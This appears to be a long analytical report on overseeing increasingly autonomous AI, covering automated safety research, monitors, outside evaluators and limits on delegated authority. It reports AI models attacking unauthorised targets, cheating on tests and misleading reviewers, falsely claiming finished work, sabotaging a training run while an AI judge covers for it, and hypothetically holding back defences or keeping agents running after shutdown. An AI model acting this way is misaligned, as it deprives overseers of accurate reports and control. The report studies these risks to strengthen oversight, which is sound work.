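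Testing a model elsewhere can be just as revealing. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a different test in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have completed more attacks partly because it is a better hacker. Even so, anyone who had concluded from OpenAI's test that Astra generally stays within its limits would have to reconsider.

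If a behaviour returns after a repair, that is especially strong evidence against the explanation behind the repair. Suppose engineers are 80% confident that a few security flaws were the whole problem, and the alternative is that the agents have a general tendency to look for ways around their limits. If the flaws were the whole problem, there is a 5% chance that the behaviour will return soon after the engineers fix them. If the agents have the general tendency, the chance is 60%. The engineers' confidence in the harmless explanation should therefore fall to 25% if the behaviour returns and rise to about 90% if it doesn't.

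The engineers can learn this only if they keep looking for the behaviour after fixing the flaws. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and its agents were back on the internet the next day. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

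## When AI produces the safeguards and the evidence

After engineers repair a safeguard, somebody has to keep checking that the repair works. AI developers increasingly give this job to AI systems, which also design repairs, run tests and write up the results.

The argument that a misaligned AI must defeat every safety gain relies on earlier AI to produce those gains, which weakens it. A system only has to defeat a safeguard that constrains it. If a misaligned system designed the safeguard, or ran the tests that convinced people it worked, the safeguard may never have constrained that system.

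### Four jobs in a safety project

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model is safe enough to run the company's computer security. Somebody has to choose what to investigate, do the research, check the results and report them to the executives who will decide. When people do all four jobs, a misaligned model can influence the decision mainly through how it behaves in tests.

If AI does the research, people can still ask the right question and notice a poor answer. If AI also checks the research, people see only results that passed the AI's checks. An AI that chooses the problems may give people correct answers to unimportant questions, and checking those answers won't reveal which important questions were left out. If AI writes the final report as well, the executives depend on its judgement of how the evidence fits together, so they keep formal authority over the decision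 but lose much of the real authority.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch how these jobs might pass to AI.

| Job | Early automation | Later automation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | People set targets and research directions | AI proposes directions and invents new measures of success |
| Doing the research | AI runs experiments and builds tests | AI does most of it, using increasingly unfamiliar concepts |
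| Checking | People judge how far results apply outside the experiment | People review finished work, much as a funding body reviews a grant |
| Reporting | People assemble the overall safety assessment | AI increasingly assembles it |

In this plan, each generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe. As in Greenblatt's model, the plan fails if the first generation is scheming.

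### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of code, which is a poor measure of influence because one line written by a person can determine what thousands of other lines do.

An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed code changes before they can merge. Anthropic estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is a real improvement, because very good engineers had missed those bugs. But the bugs were accidental, so the estimate doesn't show how well Claude would catch a deliberate flaw in code written by another copy of itself. People still review code, though Anthropic reports that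 they have become a bottleneck.

People still choose most of the problems. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would do next. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the researcher 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions.

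In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

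In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, which passed about 50 to people. Business Today reports that one or two records in every thousand were flagged, which implies that people looked at about one in every one to two million. People couldn't read many more, so what they learn about the agents depends heavily on how the automated systems choose those 50.

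### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well Claude could do safety research with little human help. They picked ten alignment failures, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to reduce it by retraining a small, openly available model.

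Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before testing it. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The copies could read each other's results and build on them.

The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

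share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so Claude had to make progress on every benchmark. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

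For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept an extra benchmark hidden from Claude. The top-scoring method improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and written about at least one of the failures, and they could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

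The comparison favored Claude, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas Claude's result was the best of about 150 scored attempts and probably owed something to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. In a fairer test, Claude started from a human idea in some runs and chose its own direction in others. It performed about equally well in both, which suggests that it did not need a person's idea once people had chosen the benchmarks.

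People therefore kept the first job, and Claude did most of the second and third. Copies of Claude reviewed each method's code before training and compared it with the paper. After the runs, an automated monitor searched all 1,601 records for cheating, and Claude confirmed 39 cases (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. Most were attempts to get a higher score by chance by resubmitting an unchanged method, but in eight cases Claude tried to mislead the reviewer.

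The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the automated checks found, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The hidden benchmarks are better evidence because the operating system blocked Claude's access to the data, so the protection did not depend on Claude's honesty.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained version scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is a small version of what Greenblatt hopes for. But the audit covered the same ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the similar scores do not mean the two versions were equally well aligned overall.

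The study also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and Claude could work only on failures that people already knew how to measure. The paper's term "well-characterized" therefore describes the result better than the blog version's broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The King Lear problem is not a well-characterized failure, because no benchmark can safely test for it.

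### Mistakes that nobody intended

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated safety research could badly mislead people even if no AI is scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a much more capable AI will be safe.

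Developers often train AI on human approval. When people judge a task badly, this training removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make kinds of mistakes that human reviewers don't expect, and produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can often catch such errors today, but may not be able to as tasks get harder to check.

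Human research contains undetected errors too, and nobody has measured whether safety research done by AI contains more. In most sciences, researchers eventually correct their errors when later experiments fail or a technology doesn't work. People may not get the chance to correct an error in safety research if it leads them to deploy a misaligned system they can't switch off.

Even correct papers can add up to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming, but share a hidden assumption. Suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads them. Each paper has an 80% chance of being reassuring if the model is not scheming, and 40% if it is. If the papers are independent and all ten are reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case every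 paper would be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming then falls only to 11%, about the same as after one reassuring independent paper.

An executive who reads a summary of the ten papers would have trouble seeing this, because the summary could describe each paper accurately and still be wrong by a factor of more than 400.

### Would people notice a missing defence?

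Demski feared that a misaligned AI could hold back useful defences. In the forum discussion of Buterin's essay, Davidson doubted that it could do so without giving itself away. People might discover that it lacked an insight it should have had. They could then train it to stop holding back, which might even remove the misalignment.

Kokotajlo thought an AI could hold back quite easily. He argued by comparison that if OpenAI's leaders cared a great deal about preventing concentrated power, they would be developing better ways to govern their company and lobbying to make them mandatory everywhere. Their failure to do so would look very suspicious if everyone agreed that they should. But there is no such agreement, so they can do little, or do something only vaguely related, without looking as suspicious. Similarly, a misaligned AI could work on many impressive defensive projects while neglecting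 the ones that mattered.

Davidson then proposed a test in which the company would ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI missed, this would be some evidence of misalignment. He admitted that a company probably wouldn't make this much effort, and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

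How much the test reveals depends on how often an honest AI would miss a good idea. Suppose an honest AI would miss at least one of the experts' best ideas 60% of the time, and an AI that was holding back would do so 90% of the time. If the company had thought there was a 10% chance that its AI was holding back, a missed idea would raise that to only 14%. The company could learn more by running the same comparison on subjects where the AI has no reason to hold back. If the AI were much better than the experts at everything except defence, that would be stronger evidence that it was holding back.

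The test also becomes weaker as AI overtakes the experts. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude closed 85% of the deception gap, while the human researchers closed 20%. If Claude had closed 40%, people who knew only the human result would have had no reason to think it had underperformed. Comparison with experts can therefore show that an AI did worse than people could, but not that it did its best.

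Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that outside experts could also list the ten best ways to limit OpenAI's power, and the company might not be doing any of them. Few people would complain, and their complaints would not work. He expected the staff of a company with a misaligned AI to have the same trouble. They could not tell an evil AI from one that was behaving reasonably but not quite as they would like. Some would conclude that the AI was evil but fail to persuade enough of their colleagues.

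Anthropic's use of computing power shows how hard it is to tell whether safety work is being neglected. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development went to safety work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company warned this is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power. Some people will still think 6% is far too little, but reasonable people disagree about the right figure, so a low one is weak evidence of bad intent, whether a company or an AI chose it.

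Finnveden thought the outcome depended on how many people were pushing. A few non-profits would have little influence over OpenAI, but the US government and an overwhelming majority of civil society would have a lot. He thought a company's staff had similar power over their AI, so they could make a substantial difference if they were united. Kokotajlo was persuaded, and made an exception for a company whose whole staff distrusts its AI. Staff are least likely to unite when their AI has a long record of useful work and the evidence against it is ambiguous.

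Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that it matters more whether people can work out how to evaluate alignment than whether they can build an aligned human-level AI themselves. A misaligned AI would then have to keep people from discovering how to evaluate it. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do so might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than people. If such an AI had learned to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, it might have to hide that knowledge for a long time.

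Lifland's point also explains why better defences are not enough. Unless people can evaluate alignment for themselves, they have to infer an AI's aims from the quality of its work, and they might not know which of its defences to trust.

### Checking is often easier than producing

The optimistic case begins with the fact that people can often check a result they couldn't have produced. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97, no matter who found it or why.

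Formal proofs have the same advantage. Researchers can write a proof in a language so precise that a small, simple program can check each step. An AI could write a program along with a proof that the program never sends data outside the company. The checker is an ordinary program that people can inspect, so it does not share an AI's training data or blind spots.

However, people still have to decide whether the proof covers what they care about. A program that provably sends no data to the internet may have some other weakness. And nobody knows how to turn "this system has no hidden aims" into a precise statement about the billions of numbers in a neural network. Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the forum discussion, argued that a superintelligence would use even mathematical proofs to exploit flaws in the proof checker or in people's understanding of what the proof meant. Several independently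 written checkers would help with the first problem but not the second.

People can check an AI's experiments by replicating them. If an AI reports that a training method reduces deception, people can run the method again and measure the result on benchmarks the AI has never seen. They don't have to repeat every experiment. Rerunning a random 80 of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study would have given people about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 39 cases of cheating. But a random check is much less likely to find a single crucial error. If only one method had been flawed, the chance of including it would have been 5%.

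People who rerun an experiment also adopt its assumptions. If a benchmark for honesty measures whether a model sounds honest, every replication will give the same misleading result. To catch the error, they would need a different way of measuring honesty and an independent reason to trust it.

Developers could also have each other's models check the work. Another company's model may have no stake in protecting the model that did the work. But if Demski is right about the effects of similar training, the two models may overlook the same things.

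People can measure this overlap. Suppose they plant 100 errors in a collection of research, and two models each miss 20. If the models' mistakes are independent, they should miss about four of the same errors. If they miss 15 of the same errors, the second model is catching only five of the 20 that the first missed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise, in which one team hides errors and another tries to find them with AI help. The main limitation is that people can plant only errors they can think of.

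When a question has no clear test, researchers hope to break it into parts that people can judge more easily. For example, two AI systems might debate a claim until their disagreement narrows to one point that a person can check. This should help when the disputed point is factual. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts will still be hard to judge, and that existing methods do not show how to combine parts that depend on the same assumptions.

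One proposal is to test methods of checking AI work on questions that experts can answer but other people can't. Researchers could ask non-experts to judge the work with AI help, then compare their verdicts with the experts'. This would at least show whether a method works before anyone relies on it for questions that no human can answer.

AI could also help develop the checks. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes evaluating the output of AI research from evaluating the process that produced it. Carlsmith hopes automated researchers can do a huge amount of experimental work to improve both kinds of evaluation. This would be especially valuable if it left people with tools whose accuracy they could test themselves, because they could keep using those tools even if they stopped trusting the AI that helped build them.

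### How the evidence reaches outsiders

A careful check is of little use to a board or regulator that never hears about it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that public evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

For 11 weeks, ending in late October 2026, Anthropic let METR's researchers examine unreleased models and internal data and interview staff. The researchers concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their very uncertain estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant and that it made few fully autonomous contributions.

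Outside investigators can also disagree with a company. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known this.

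But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and readers know that the evidence existed, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it saw.

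Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators cannot read everything that 30,000 agents produce. If they read only the records that the company's automated monitors select, they will miss whatever the monitors miss, so they should also choose some records at random.

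## Limits on the authority overseers grant

Evaluators inside an AI company can give overseers better evidence, but overseers who trust a system may never ask for it. Many other safeguards also depend on overseers having doubts. An emergency shutdown works only if somebody wants to use it, and a board with the right to demand an audit is unlikely to demand one if it sees no need. Since an AI that gains power by consent also gains its overseers' trust, limits on its authority have to keep working when everyone in charge believes it is safe. Limits that take effect on a fixed date, or that an outsider controls, are more likely to do this than limits that depend on an overseer becoming suspicious.

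Suppose a US state hands its purchasing to an AI system in the same five stages as the hospital group, from giving advice to managing other AI systems. The system buys everything from road salt to insulin for prisons and saves the state $50 million a year. Legislators want to keep the savings but also be able to take back control of purchasing.

### Lessons from government agencies

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in administrative law, which controls what government agencies may do. Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies, which usually understand their fields better than the legislators who created them and the judges who review their decisions. An agency may also drift from its purpose, for instance by growing too close to the industry it regulates.

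American law limits the authority delegated to agencies in several ways. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Agencies must announce proposed rules, consider the public's comments, and give their true reasons for a decision. They can't make up a justification afterwards. Judges can enforce these requirements without being experts. In a 1983 case that Caputo cites, the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency hadn't explained why it didn't consider requiring airbags alone.

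The state could borrow most of this. It could instruct the system by law to buy what departments request at the best price, a much narrower mandate than improving purchasing. It could also require published reasons for every large contract and let losing bidders challenge them. This check should still work even if officials trust the system, because losing bidders want the contract and have a reason to look for faults. It would be weaker if the bidders relied on the same AI to judge whether they had a case.

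Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often doesn't fit AI. One important difference is that people run agencies. A purchasing officer knows that if she steers contracts to a friend, she may lose her career or go to prison. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that an AI faces nothing comparable. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but the serious consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. He calls this accountability asymmetry. Legal liability gives those organisations a reason to be careful, but it mostly applies after the harm is done.

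DeBardeleben considers giving AI systems something to lose, but warns that a system keen to preserve itself might hide its defects or resist shutdown. A patient misaligned AI would already stand to lose its chance of gaining more authority, but that would keep it honest only until it had enough authority.

The duty to give true reasons is also harder to enforce against an AI. Colleagues or old emails may expose an official who lies about her reasons, but an AI's written explanation may have little to do with what produced its decision. Caputo hopes that interpretability and monitoring of AI reasoning will eventually let people learn more about an AI's motives than about a human agency's. But a year later, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which suggests that overseers can't count on this yet.

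Legislatures and courts can take power back from an agency. In 1984 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws, and in 2024 it reversed itself. Judges could take this work back after 40 years because they had kept interpreting laws in other cases. If a state left all its purchasing to an AI, its officials would have no similar way to stay in practice.

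### Authority that expires

Overseers can grant authority that ends on a fixed date unless they renew it. Lawmakers call this a sunset clause. Texas applies one to most of its state agencies, which close unless legislators vote to keep them.

If nobody acts, authority with an expiry date ends instead of continuing. Suppose the state's system is misaligned, and each serious review has a 20% chance of revealing this. If officials who trust the system review it about once every ten years, the chance of discovery is about 2% a year, or about 10% over five years. If its authority expires annually and renewal requires a serious review, the five-year chance is 67%. But if the annual review becomes a formality with a 2% chance of finding anything, the five-year chance falls back to about 10%.

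A good record shouldn't be enough for a government to renew an AI system's authority, because a patient misaligned system would have an excellent record. Renewal could depend instead on factors such as how many other permissions the system holds, whether staff can still do the work without it, and whether another supplier could take over. The system can't improve these conditions by behaving well, although it could misreport them if officials let it compile the figures.

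Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, proposes a similar rule. If the evidence behind an approval goes out of date, the organisation should renew the approval on current evidence before the system takes further consequential actions. A new model, tool or permission should also trigger a reassessment. If evidence is missing or unreliable, the organisation should reduce the system's permissions, even if nobody has shown that anything is wrong. This shifts the burden of proof to the overseer, who would have to justify the system's continued authority even when a warning sign has a plausible harmless explanation.

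### A week without the system

The right to refuse renewal is of little use to a state that can't manage without the system. To test whether it can, the state could suspend the system's authority for one week a year, without warning, and have people do the purchasing.

Suppose the system places 4,000 orders a day, of which 1,200 are urgent. If a trained employee can place 20 orders a day, the state needs 60 people to cover the urgent ones. At $100,000 each, they cost $6 million a year, or 12% of what the system saves. They could spend the rest of the year checking the system's work. If budget cuts had reduced the team to 25, it would fall 700 urgent orders short on the first day. The week would go badly, but the state would learn that it depended on the system while it could still switch it back on.

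This test measures whether people can do without the AI, so it doesn't require anyone to know what the AI wants, and a patient misaligned system can't pass it for them. The system could still make the test misleading, for example if it had written the manuals and supplier lists that staff use during the week.

After withdrawing authority, the state also has to check that the AI has lost it. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its power to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but another software agent, which the system had given part of the job, keeps issuing changes. Once the purchasing system manages other AI systems, it could also leave agents running after its own authority is withdrawn. The state would therefore need records from its banks and suppliers, because the AI can't alter those.

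OpenAI's "Control Room" can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, without each research project needing its own off switch. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks after seeing failures that earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding tests, monitoring and more control for users. OpenAI withdrew access because the model had visibly misbehaved, whereas withdrawing authority on a schedule would also cover systems that had never shown a problem.

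### Who approves a grant

The purchasing department benefits from the system's savings, and the developer earns more as customers use the system more widely. Neither should have the final say on expanding the system's authority. The state could require the consent of its elected auditor, whose budget doesn't depend on the savings.

DeBardeleben also recommends this kind of separation within an AI deployment. In his example, one component proposes an action and another criticises it after seeing the underlying evidence. Sensitive actions need additional approval, and a component with limited access carries them out. An auditor later checks whether the system's authority has grown gradually through many decisions that each seemed reasonable. That auditor might have noticed what the ten hospital managers were doing together.

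The reviewers need different information, different goals or independently developed software. DeBardeleben cites Anthropic simulations in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge read the record and did not report the agent, because the judge shared its objection.

DeBardeleben calls the whole arrangement structural trust, meaning that people rely on limits, records and separate approval as well as on the system's good behaviour. He accepts that structural trust can't make up for a badly underestimated risk, since people use their estimate of the risk to decide how strict the controls should be. Overseers who trust a misaligned AI have badly underestimated the risk. The state should therefore set limits on the system before it has built up a good record, and require the auditor's consent to loosen them.

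The auditor may also come to trust the system, or may be a poor auditor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a related objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He complains that Amodei's proposals for regulating AI deal at length with aligning AI but never with aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies to write the rules to suit themselves. The state could reduce the risk from an unreliable auditor by giving it the power to refuse the system new authority but not to grant any.

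### Evidence from outsiders

The auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from the developer or its models. Every month, whether or not anyone was worried, she could have staff examine 200 random contracts, including the bids the system rejected. If suppliers that run on the developer's AI made up a tenth of the market, they should win about 20 of the 200. If they won 60, she would have good reason to investigate.

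AI companies began admitting outside investigators on a larger scale in autumn 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those Anthropic's risk assessors use. Anthropic gave up its right to block their publications. It can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of a model's design, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms look better than those of METR's separate study of Anthropic's research speed, from which Anthropic removed some of the key findings.

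OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether the company's models might covertly work against it and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

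An evaluator that works inside an AI company may not be independent of it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. Other evaluators have published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties.

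Even if evaluators are independent, there may be too few of them. Anthropic gives independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks, and compares this to the way regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

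Evaluators' right to publish their findings is valuable when a company's leaders trust their model, because outsiders can read what the leaders would have ignored. But these evaluators cannot stop the company from giving a model more authority.

### Decisions that stay with people

People could keep some decisions for themselves however good the AI's record is. Caputo suggests that humans should set the thresholds for critical AI risks and the rules for autonomous AI in the military, or at least closely instruct and supervise any AI that does so. In a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI writes that whether to let AI improve itself without human involvement must depend on "informed democratic choices" and on people's ability to keep control.

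In the procurement example, the state could reserve four decisions:

- expanding the system's permissions
- choosing its successor
- appointing or paying its auditors
- cutting the staff who can work without it

No official could delegate these decisions to the system, even one who sincerely trusted it, because a mistake in one of them could leave the state unable to correct later mistakes, while a bad glove contract only costs money.

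Such a rule protects formal authority better than real authority, because the governor could sign whatever the system drafted. She should therefore have to see the original evidence, hear from someone who opposes the grant, and explain her decision in her own words. She could realistically do this for four decisions a year, but not for 4,000 orders a day. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz predicts that competition will push people to remove humans from any process in which they no longer contribute. A short list of rare decisions gives officials less reason to remove humans from the process.

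The table shows which limit would do most at each stage of the state's delegation.

| What the system does | Main limit | Does the limit survive trust in the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | The auditor's monthly sample | Yes, if the auditor gathers her own evidence |
| Drafts orders | Published reasons that losing bidders can challenge | Mostly, because bidders have their own reasons to look |
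| Places orders | Annual expiry | Only if the review is serious |
| Spends a budget alone | A week without the system | Yes, while legislators fund the staff |
| Manages other systems | A decision reserved for the legislature, with the auditor's consent | Partly, because both may trust the system |

If the system favoured certain suppliers from the start, the auditor's sample would probably reveal it. But the system might favour nobody until it controlled the other systems. Until then, its contracts would look fair, its reasons would hold up and it would pass every review. People would still be able to do the work, because they would do it without the system for a week each year, so legislators could refuse the final grant of authority or reverse it.

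### What exists in December 2026

OpenAI has adopted safety cases, a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

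The context of a safety case matters because a case for letting an AI draft orders doesn't cover letting it place them. If overseers required a new safety case each time they expanded an AI's authority, developers would have to justify the added authority as well as the model.

OpenAI uses safety cases mainly for training. In posts quoted in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), Altman wrote that the company now prepares one before any major run of reinforcement learning (training on scored tasks) that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. The guidelines that followed on 29 September do not cover the use of finished models and describe safety cases as "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

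Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. This limits authority, because a model that fails a review can't go on to the next stage. But the bodies that may review or oversee these decisions are OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a model they trust can advance without any outsider's agreement.

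Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to independent outside auditors in the White House accord, signed in September, but the accord is voluntary. Illinois passed an audit law in 2026, and audits under it begin in 2028. Auditors can find out whether a developer's safeguards work, but an audit doesn't limit how much authority a customer may give the developer's model.

According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has a more direct limit. When the company finishes training a model more capable than any before it, it waits 14 days before letting that model help develop later ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes this as a trial the company is still planning. Such a rule would apply even if every researcher trusted the model. Its main weakness is an exemption for safety work, which a misaligned model could use to influence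 the evidence about itself and its successors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he also proposes embedded evaluators, risk assessments before companies train or use advanced models internally, and government power to block unsafe models. On the same day, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the international standards OpenAI proposed in September would explicitly exclude licensing or approval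 of models.

Most of these measures and proposals test models or govern what developers do with them. None would stop a state from giving its procurement system permanent control of every budget.

### Benefits lost and rivals ahead

Limits on authority have drawbacks. A week without the purchasing system means late deliveries, and making a model wait three months before it joins a research project may delay useful discoveries. These drawbacks are easiest to accept where the system can still do most of its work. The state spends $6 million a year on its staff but keeps the other $44 million of savings.

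An AI company with competitors has more to lose by waiting. Suppose each new model does research 20% faster than the last, and the company keeps using the old model during the wait. A 14-day wait then sets the company back about 2.3 days of progress, and a 90-day wait sets it back 15. With four new models a year, that adds up to about nine days a year for the shorter wait and 60 for the longer one. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if only one company waited 90 days for each model, it could lose much of its lead in a year. This helps explain why he wants a law that applies to everyone.

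Voluntary restraint may also simply help competitors. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four new frontier models. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that pausing its strongest models in September had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

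In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is not enough and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would protect people from a superintelligence whether or not it was trusted, but only if other countries couldn't build one.

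### Overseers can repeal their own limits

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise, so it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and those that had stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

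That argument may be right, but it applies to almost any limit a company adopts alone. Anthropic removed its limit when it had become hard to keep, which is when a limit matters most. The later six-week delay shows that the company will still slow down without a binding promise. But its leaders delayed because they were concerned about security and alignment. If they had trusted their next model and their security, the revised policy would not have required them to wait while rivals were close behind.

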